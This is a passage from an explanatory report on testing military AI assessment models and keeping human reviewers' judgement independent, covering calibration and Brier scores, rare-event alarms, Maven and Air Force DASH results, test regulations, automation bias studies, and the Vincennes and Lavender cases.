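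The case for continuous learning is much weaker for judgements of intention. The border staff gets a handful of resolved cases a year, so a model that updates itself every minute has almost no confirmed outcomes to learn from in between, and staged exercises and its own labels can mislead it throughout. The staff loses little by reviewing the model's likelihoods every few months and whenever a drift test or new doctrine gives them a reason to. Between reviews, the model's conclusions can still change with every report.

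Continuous learning is still useful as a second opinion. The staff can let a copy of the model learn from every case while the approved version produces the assessments. When the copy's figure for the hospital image falls to 18% after one exercise and then keeps falling, the staff can see from the gap between the two versions that something about the exercises has changed. They can then find out what changed before anyone relies on the lower figure.

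## Testing the model before use and after each revision

When a revision lowers the border staff's figure for the hospital image from 29% to 11%, the person approving it can examine the reason for the change and still not know which figure is more accurate. Only outcomes can show that, and attacks are too rare to provide many. A reviewer therefore has to judge how strong the evidence from a test is, as well as whether the model passed.

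### Four things to test

The border staff can test its system at four points, and a good result at one doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. The new image classifier from the previous section would do well if tested alone, but the unrevised network that uses its reports would still give 29% where it should give 16%. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that, for military AI in general, technical measures may not correlate with performance in operations.

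| What to test | A typical question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | How many of the hospitals in these images did the classifier find, and how many ordinary camps did it label as hospitals? | Images of units whose identity the staff has confirmed in some other way |
| Probabilities | Of the build-ups to which the model gave a 30% chance of attack, did about 30% lead to one? | What the army later did |
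| The recommendation | Was it sensible to suggest putting a reserve brigade on shorter notice, given what the staff knew then? | Experienced officers who don't know whether a person or a machine made the suggestion |
| The person and the model together | Do analysts judge build-ups better with the model than without it? | The same outcomes, with analysts assigned at random to work with or without the model |

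The staff should also test its stored records by checking a random sample of entries against recent images. Such a check might find a case like the school at Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring naval compound since some time between 2013 and 2016. Even a perfect image classifier would not have corrected an old database entry that nobody used it to recheck.

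### Scoring a probability

To check calibration, the staff groups the model's past forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. Small groups provide little evidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 20 events a 30% chance, anywhere from two to ten of them may well occur. Twenty forecasts would therefore usually fail to expose a model whose 30% forecasts come true only 15% of the time.

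A staff that sees only a few build-ups a year can collect more forecasts by asking smaller questions, such as whether a brigade will still be in place on Friday. Good calibration on those questions is encouraging, but it may not extend to forecasts of attacks.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless because it lacks what forecasters call discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous build-ups from harmless ones. If one build-up in 20 leads to an attack, a model that gives every build-up a 5% chance of leading to an attack is calibrated but has no discrimination.

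The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the build-up near the border turns out to have been an exercise, the staff's 0.29 probability of attack preparation scores 0.08. The 0.72 from the staff that counted the ally's relayed copy as a new report scores 0.51 (both scores use the unrounded probabilities). If the army had been preparing an attack, the scores would have been the other way round, and the staff that made the mistake would have had the better score.

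One build-up therefore can't show which staff has the better method. If the likelihoods are right, 29% of build-ups with such a hospital image would be attack preparations. Over many such build-ups, the correct method would average 0.20 and the double-counting method 0.39.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because rare events make good scores easy to get. In the border staff's file of 40 build-ups, a forecaster who always answered 5% would score 0.05. A border model's score on the same cases means little unless it is lower than that.

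### When the event is rare

Some systems either give a warning or give none, without stating a probability. Such a system has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of real events for which it gives no warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which it gives one.

Suppose the border staff also runs a simple alarm every week, whether or not troops are gathering, and that an attack is in preparation in 1% of weeks. The alarm detects 90% of attack preparations, so its miss rate is 10%, and its false-alarm rate is 5%. In 10,000 such weeks, the results would be:

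| | Attack in preparation | No attack in preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings, about 15%, are correct. The model detects 90% of attack preparations and gives false warnings in only 5% of quiet weeks, but quiet weeks are so much more common that false warnings far outnumber correct ones.

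The phrase "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous. The rate as defined above is 5% in this example, but some people use the phrase for the share of warnings that are false, which is 85%. A reviewer who sees a low false-alarm rate in a supplier's brochure should ask which definition the supplier used. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The alarm is right in 95% of weeks, but an alarm that never sounded would be right in 99%.

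Raising the detection rate to 100% would make only 17% of warnings correct, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make 48% correct. For a rare event, a developer therefore usually gains more from reducing false alarms than from improving detection. A test on equal numbers of dangerous and quiet weeks would hide how many warnings are wrong in practice, since 95% of the warnings in it would be correct.

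An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful. It raises the estimated chance that an attack is in preparation from 1% to 15%, which may justify sending a drone to look, but probably not mobilising a division. If there is no alarm, the estimate falls to about 0.1%.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the classifier makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The result is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but it can't show that the rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that it is below 0.1%, the staff would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

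The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred pictures of one hospital on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Even a correlation of 0.1 between trials makes 300 of them equivalent to only about ten independent trials, according to the formula in the section on combining reports. Ten independent trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

The border staff can test its model far less well on attacks, because it has only two on file. Even if the model had given a warning before both, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%. A quoted 90% detection rate for attacks must therefore come from simulations, other borders or somebody's judgement, and the reviewer should find out which.

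The 300 trials tested the old version of the model, so their result may not hold for a revised one. If the staff kept the 300 cases, they can run the new version on them. If it makes one error, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.6%. If it makes none, the old conclusion holds again, provided the developers didn't use those cases to make the revision and the cases still resemble what the sensors now detect.

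### How well human analysts do

The natural comparison for a model is the analysts who would otherwise do the work. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal versions of reports from 2005 to 2011. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged.

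The average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes divide it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance depends only on how often the events occurred, and it equals the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. The analysts did much better than that, mostly because they were good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. On 94% of the forecasts they were on the right side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policy.

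These results are impressive but need careful interpretation. Mandel and Barnes excluded one fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague to judge clearly, though including them with partial marks raised the score only from 0.074 to 0.090. The events were also split fairly evenly between those that happened and those that didn't. At the border, a score of 0.074 would be poor, because always answering 5% scores 0.05 there.

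Mandel and Barnes then corrected the underconfidence by moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. On the analysts' own scale, 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted and scored the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones.

This correction also turns 10% into 0%, which is a worse problem for warning. One of the study's sample forecasts gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The correction would delete that warning, even though it improves forecasts on average. Schweitzer's office banned zeros to avoid much the same problem.

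*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found very good calibration along with underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. But most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Neither Maven nor Delta has a public record of how accurate its users' forecasts are, so outsiders can't tell whether either system's users now assess situations better than these Canadian analysts did without AI.

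### Maven's image recognition

The public figures on Maven's accuracy measure object detection. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The comparison comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which also put Maven's rate below 30% in bad conditions.

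No newer comparison seems to be public. Image recognition has improved since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the version of Maven that staffs use today. Maven's first deployment in 2017 reached about 80% after six revisions, but the terrain, the objects and the way of counting may all have differed, so the figures don't show that the software got worse between 2017 and 2024. A single percentage also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, which matter differently to someone counting tanks.

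The drop in the model's performance in bad conditions is probably the finding that will stay relevant longest. An average over mostly clear days would hide the drop, and an army that wants to move unseen will prefer bad weather. The staff therefore needs separate results for each type of terrain, season and sensor, with enough trials in each.

Even good separate figures for people and software would not show how well they work together. Suppose an analyst recognises 84% of the vehicles she looks at, the software finds 60%, and their errors are unrelated. If she searches the whole image herself and also accepts the software's correct finds, together they identify 94%. If she checks only the boxes the software has drawn, they identify 50%, which is worse than either alone. The routine makes the difference, so the staff has to test the one it will use. Real errors are seldom unrelated. Snow,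 for example, makes recognition harder for both, and analysts may look less carefully when the software has already searched the image.

### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force tested AI recommendations in 2025 in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, six companies and one Air Force team built tools that propose which weapon to use against a target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development.

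Henley adds that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is an expectation for a revised version. Until the Air Force runs that version on problems its developers haven't seen, 70% is the measured result. If a tool proposes 300 options per problem and 70% are valid, its user has to find the 90 invalid ones.

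Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the series, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The machines produced options in about eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for people, but those options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a tool that chose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud.

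DASH 3, held that autumn, moved on to whole courses of action. 97% of the best machine's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans. People took about 19 minutes, and the machines took less than one. These figures also come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

The Air Force also scored the answers. It has the expertise, but the scores would show the value of its own programme. Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* mentions whether the scorers knew which plans came from machines, or how many plans each percentage is based on. Independent scorers who didn't know where each plan came from would have made the result much stronger with little extra work.

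The comparison is also between the best machine and people in general. Picking the best of several results overstates how good the winner is. If seven tools each had an 80% chance of solving any problem, the best score over 20 problems would average about 91%. Such luck is too small to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but neither account gives the average for all the machines or the score of the best human team. Either figure would make the comparison fairer.

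Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the people were at a disadvantage in other ways. The organisers chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, and the people forgot some of what they read. The company behind the 97% result had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narratives so that its software could read them. The result therefore shows what a well-prepared tool can do against stressed people on an unfamiliar task. This is useful because such tasks arise in war, but a staff that has watched the same border for years is in a different position.

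Results from planning carry over to assessment only in part. The planners in DASH 3 were given the facts, including figures for how well each weapon works, and had to combine them without breaking any rules. An assessor has to work out the facts from reports that may be late, duplicated or false. A machine that keeps all 20 pages in memory has a clear advantage in planning, but that doesn't help with assessment if two of the pages repeat the same wrong report. DASH 3 also tested the handling of weather only partly, because people added its effects by hand.

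Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, in DASH 3. We can't estimate an error rate from this result without knowing how many outputs the team checked. Even if it found none in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be near 1%.

DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, which is the right comparison for decision support. The published figures for DASH 3 instead compare machines with people. One participant called some of the machines' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A more useful measure would be how many of the plans were valid after officers had worked on them, and how long their work took.

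### What the test rules require

*Department of Defense Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules on operational testing, which means testing a system under realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers. The developers never see the fourth, the independent test set, which must represent real operations, contain examples unlike the training data, and allow for erroneous inputs.

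Withholding data is the most valuable of these rules, because a developer who knows the test questions can build a model that answers only those. The border staff would have to set aside some of the 40 old build-ups before anyone calculates a likelihood from them. With so few cases, that would be a real loss, since setting aside one of the two attacks would leave only one to learn from and one to test on. The staff could instead leave out one build-up at a time, build the model from the other 39 and score it on the one left out, though the people who choose the hypotheses will still remember all 40.

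The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Its example metrics are accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the detection rate, so the weekly alarm has 15% precision and 90% recall. None of these metrics measures whether events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, so a reviewer of a model that gives probabilities should also ask for calibration and Brier scores.

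As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI. It is to be updated once test procedures for such systems mature. This is a large gap, since staffs now use language models to summarise and interpret reports. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) relies on an operational design domain, the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work. Testers must cover the whole domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside it. Once the system is in use, somebody must monitor whether conditions are still inside the domain. For the border staff, new medical regulations in the other army would arguably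 take the model outside its domain, even if every sensor worked as before.

The directive also notes that developers may need to over-represent rare classes in their data so that the model learns to recognise them. This is sensible for training, but it brings back the base-rate problem if testers calculate precision on the same mixture. The directive allows developers to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the human judgement it replaces. That argument requires a fair measurement of how well people perform, which DASH 3 does not provide.

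The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It promised a review at least every two years, with one due in November 2026. This year its Defence AI Centre published a handbook of practical steps. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle and gives templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits. The handbook also has system cards, because a model card alone doesn't show the risks of the system around the model. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, concedes that differences between AI and ordinary software can create safety risks that are hard to quantify.

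### Who checks the testers

The US Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to give the defence secretary and Congress an independent view of whether weapons work. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and described the functions being cut as redundant or non-essential.

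Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Its staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. GAO's table shows 45 posts in January 2026, a partial recovery from the 30 that critics usually quote.

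In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress point out that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route were on the oversight list in February. They also object that the oversight office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies online.

In February, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon office that issues guidance on testing AI is now called the Super Intelligence Office, and experts are asking it to publish as much as it did under its old name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

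These cuts leave fewer people outside a programme who can question its test results, at a time when developers can revise a model in days. The armed services still run their own tests of AI systems, as the office's role is mainly to oversee that testing.

### Retesting after a change

Britain and the United States both require retesting. The British directive requires testers to check existing behaviours (regression testing) as well as new ones after an update, because a model can lose old behaviours when it gains new ones. The US manual requires each programme to set its own criteria in advance for what will trigger new tests after fielding, and to plan how it will monitor changes in the design or the environment.

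For the border staff, reasonable criteria would depend on what has changed.

| What changed | What the old trials still show | What to run before use |
|---|---|---|
| One likelihood in the network | How well the classifier works | Every stored case again, including past and invented attacks |
| The image classifier | That the network worked with the old classifier's reports | Withheld images first, then stored cases from the image to the final probability |
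| The language model or its prompt | Very little about anything it writes | The same reports through both versions, several times each, because the answers vary |
| The army's habits, with the system unchanged | How the model performed under the old habits | Recent cases, scored separately from the old ones |

Suppose the staff runs the old and new classifiers on the same 300 images, and the new one corrects 12 of the old one's errors but makes four new ones. The new classifier is probably better, though two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The staff should look at the four images that only the new version got wrong. If all four show field hospitals under camouflage, the new version may be worse for warning even though it makes fewer errors in total.

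Each test also makes the test set less useful for later tests. Once developers know which cases their model failed, they will work on those cases, and the next score will partly measure how well they fixed them. The same happens more slowly if developers see only the total scores but submit version after version and keep the best. Testers therefore have to keep adding new cases and retiring those the developers have seen.

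Testing the model on examples its builders haven't seen is easy enough with images of trucks, but the border staff can't do it with attacks because they all know both of the attacks on file. Invented attacks can partly make up for this, preferably written by people who didn't build the model and don't know its list of indicators. Even then, a good score shows only that the model recognises the kinds of attack its testers could imagine.

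## Keeping human judgement independent of the model

Testing cannot remove every error from a model, so armed forces usually promise that a person will check its output before anyone acts on it. This check makes the output safer only if the person can tell when the model is wrong.

Suppose the border staff's software produces 100 assessments, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who works out her own answer to each one catches half of the errors and leaves 5. Another reviewer, who reads the model's answer first and then looks for reasons to doubt it, catches only one error and leaves 9. Both reviewers sign the assessments they approve, but the second reviewer's checking lowers the chance that a signed assessment is wrong only from 10% to about 9%.

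Reviewers also reject correct assessments. If the first reviewer replaces one in ten of the 90 correct assessments with wrong answers, she adds 9 errors while removing 5, so her review increases the total number of errors.

| Reviewer | Model errors left | Errors added | Total wrong out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Starts from the model's answer | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Judges independently | 5 | 0 | 5 |
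| Judges independently, but overrules one in ten correct assessments | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Automation bias leaves the model's errors in place, and algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's output when its accuracy warrants more trust, adds new ones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates automation bias into errors of commission, where somebody follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where nobody acts because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission are harder to notice, since an analyst who leaves a new image unopened because the model didn't flag it has no output to approve or reject.

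The last row of the table is plausible. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over 100 studies in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person tended to worsen results when the AI was the better of the two and to improve them when the person was. This makes sense, because an analyst who is worse than the model at the task will often be bad at choosing which of its answers to overrule.

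The comparison is demanding because a team can do worse than the model alone and still do better than the analyst alone. That result would be an improvement for a staff that previously had only analysts, but it would not show that the analyst's review makes the model's output any safer.

### Two experiments with aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the simple military task of deciding from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomised whether the advice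 was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits.

The curve is weak evidence for choosing reviewers. The statistical model behind it had almost no power to predict whether a given person would switch, and few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of about 9,000 got both quiz questions about AI fully right. Switching is also the correct choice when the advice is right. In a more helpful analysis of people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were correct rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

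Other influences were also small. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised it by under two points. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, where nobody could make this mistake. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, and differences such as practice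 scores are adjusted for, the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

The cadets were no better at avoiding the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. The study counts 44.4% of their trials and 45.1% of the public's as such rejections, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures probably overstate aversion. The trial counts, 516 and 1,592, are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so they seem to include rounds in which the person already had the right answer and the AI agreed. Keeping the first answer in those rounds isn't a rejection of advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also warn that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

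It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. They receive training in AI and in military decisions, but they differed from the public in other ways too. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who can't do the task have no independent judgement to protect. The surveys were three years apart, fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs, and no lives depended on the answers. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a staff would soon stop using software with that error rate.

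### When the software is usually right

An officer whose system has been right all month is at greater risk of automation bias than those cadets. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is likely because checking feels pointless when it never turns up an error.

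This is no reason to prefer a worse model. Suppose an update cuts the border model's errors from 10 in 100 to 2, and the reviewer relaxes so much that she catches only one in ten errors instead of half. The number she misses still falls from 5 to 1.8. But if the army across the border then changes its habits and the model's errors go back up to 10, she would miss 9 of them at her new catch rate, compared with 5 before the update.

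Constant warnings can have the same effect as constant success. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with badly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and kept doing so when the malfunctions were real. One of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The border staff could easily form the same habit with their weekly alarm, because 85% of its warnings are false.

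A staff can plant known errors in the assessments its reviewers receive to measure how many they catch, then remove any they miss before anyone acts on the assessments. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but it rules out a rate as low as 10%. The method's weakness is that planted errors resemble only the mistakes the staff has already thought of.

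### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed away from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. But in the last minute before the captain fired, his crew told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

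The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces how a warship's crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. An operator left a device for reading identification signals pointed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the approaching aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Three others backed him up, but the inquiry couldn't establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own display, and later said he'd had no reason to doubt his colleagues. The four reports may have been no better evidence than one.

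Accounts of the case disagree about what went wrong. The Stanley Center writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official report contradicts both accounts, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Its altitude data was correct, however, and the report adds that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

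The crew acted against correct data, so its error was the opposite of automation bias. It is less certain whether anyone consciously rejected the data. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on information overload and poor displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. An engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding an indicator that showed this.

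If Ding is right, teaching crews to trust Aegis more would have helped less than changing the display. The inquiry recommended research into stress, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed its findings, also wanted the displays to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited six Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for killing. According to Longreads' summary of the report, *Lavender, the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), officers in the early stages of the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or thoroughly check why the system had marked someone. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that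 it was a man, and said that humans often served as a "rubber stamp".

The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The system marked as many as 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, so that rate would mean up to 3,700 mistakes. What the reviewer looked for matters at least as much as the 20 seconds spent looking, which attracted most attention. Confirming that the target is a man can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has marked the wrong man, however long the reviewer takes.

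The Israeli military disputed the account. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and said its software consists of information management tools that help analysts. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the military also said analysts must carry out "independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the definitions in international law.

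Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. The open question is whether anyone properly analysed and vetted the targets between the software's initial screening and the strike. A rule requiring independent examination is not evidence that analysts carried one out. The accounts of six officers may also not represent the practice of a whole army.

The Conversation also mentions an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". If each review took half an hour, 50 analysts working 60-hour weeks could review 37,000 names in about six weeks. That is a lot of work, but an army could do it if it required the review before acting.

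Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude in a footnote that the initial reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. They read the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The first investigation had also criticised the limits commanders set, reporting that the army permitted the killing of 15 to 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

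A reviewer can do little to correct the errors caused by a low threshold. Suppose a well-calibrated system marks everyone to whom it gives a probability of 60% or more. It will be wrong about 40% of the people just above the line, and a reviewer would need information the system lacked to tell which ones. The two accounts are compatible, so low thresholds and hasty reviews may have occurred together. Logs of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers removed would be better evidence than either side's testimony.

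### Judging before seeing the output

The most direct way to protect an analyst's judgement is to have her write down her own probabilities before she sees the model's. Suppose she reads the reports about forward hospitals and cancelled leave and puts the probability of attack preparation at 20%, while the model's figure is 46%. When she and a colleague compare her inputs with the model's, they find that she thinks a third of exercises now include forward hospitals, while the model still assumes one in ten. The staff can then investigate how common forward hospitals are in exercises, which is more useful than agreeing on a number between 20% and 46%. If she had seen the 46% first, she might never have questioned the model's one-in-ten assumption.

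The evidence for having people judge before they see the model's output is suggestive. Edwards's students judged new items differently when they could see the computer's running result. In both aircraft experiments, everyone judged first, so the results can't show how much the order matters. Judging first isn't a complete defence, though, because people in those experiments still gave up right answers for wrong ones.

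Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it. A sensible precaution is to ask the analyst for a short reason whether she keeps her answer or changes it, so that neither choice is easier.

A reviewer who makes her own judgement before seeing the model's answer avoids being influenced by it, but she can still be misled by the data behind it. If she and the model both mistake an ally's relayed copy of an earlier report for a new one, they will both overestimate the chance of an attack, and their agreement will be no evidence that the estimate is right. The same problem arises if she checks a building against the out-of-date map the model used, as could have happened with the school at Minab. Reviewers therefore sometimes have to go back to the original reports and find out where each one came from.

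### What the screen shows

An analyst needs to see the probability of each explanation. If the screen shows only "attack preparation: 46%", she is likely to react differently than if it also lists exercise at 53% and rotation at 1%. The full list shows her that the innocent explanation is still slightly more likely, and gives her an alternative to argue for. She also needs to see how old each report is, so that she can allow for a hospital image being eight days old, for example.

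The Vincennes incident is good evidence that a missing cue can matter, but it didn't test these particular displays. It also shows the risk of displaying everything. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a similar problem on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its crew failed to recognise a stall amid many alerts. For the border staff, a reasonable screen might show all the hypotheses, the few reports that change the result most and their dates, with the rest one click away.

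Explanations of a model's output have had mixed results. Research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that the most effective designs against automation bias get users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

An analyst can judge an explanation by asking whether it would be just as convincing if the output were wrong. "Medical preparations near the border are consistent with an attack" would be, because such preparations are also consistent with an exercise. "The figure falls from 46% to 20% if a third of exercises include forward hospitals" is much better, because the analyst can check how often exercises include them. Language models can write both kinds of explanation, but probably write the first more often.

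### Second reviewers and limited time

If one independent reviewer leaves 5 of the 10 errors, a second who also catches half will leave 2.5 on average. But if the second sees the first one's signature and catches only one in ten of the remaining errors, 4.5 will be left on average, which is little better than with one reviewer. Hiding the first verdict is easy, but giving the two reviewers different evidence is harder. If they see the same evidence, both may misidentify the same camouflaged hospital, and the second review will not catch the error.

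Time is often the tighter limit. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Assessment staffs usually have longer, but they may have hundreds of outputs to review.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) recreated this kind of workload in four small workshops. Experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or on the AI's weaknesses.

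These were the participants' impressions, not measurements of how many errors they caught, but simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the border reviewer has time to examine only 20 of her 100 assessments properly. If she picks them at random, they will contain about two errors. She will catch one and leave nine, the same as if she had skimmed all 100. If she knows where the model tends to fail and picks 20 assessments that contain eight of the errors, she will catch four and leave six. She should still include a few at random to find weaknesses she doesn't know about.

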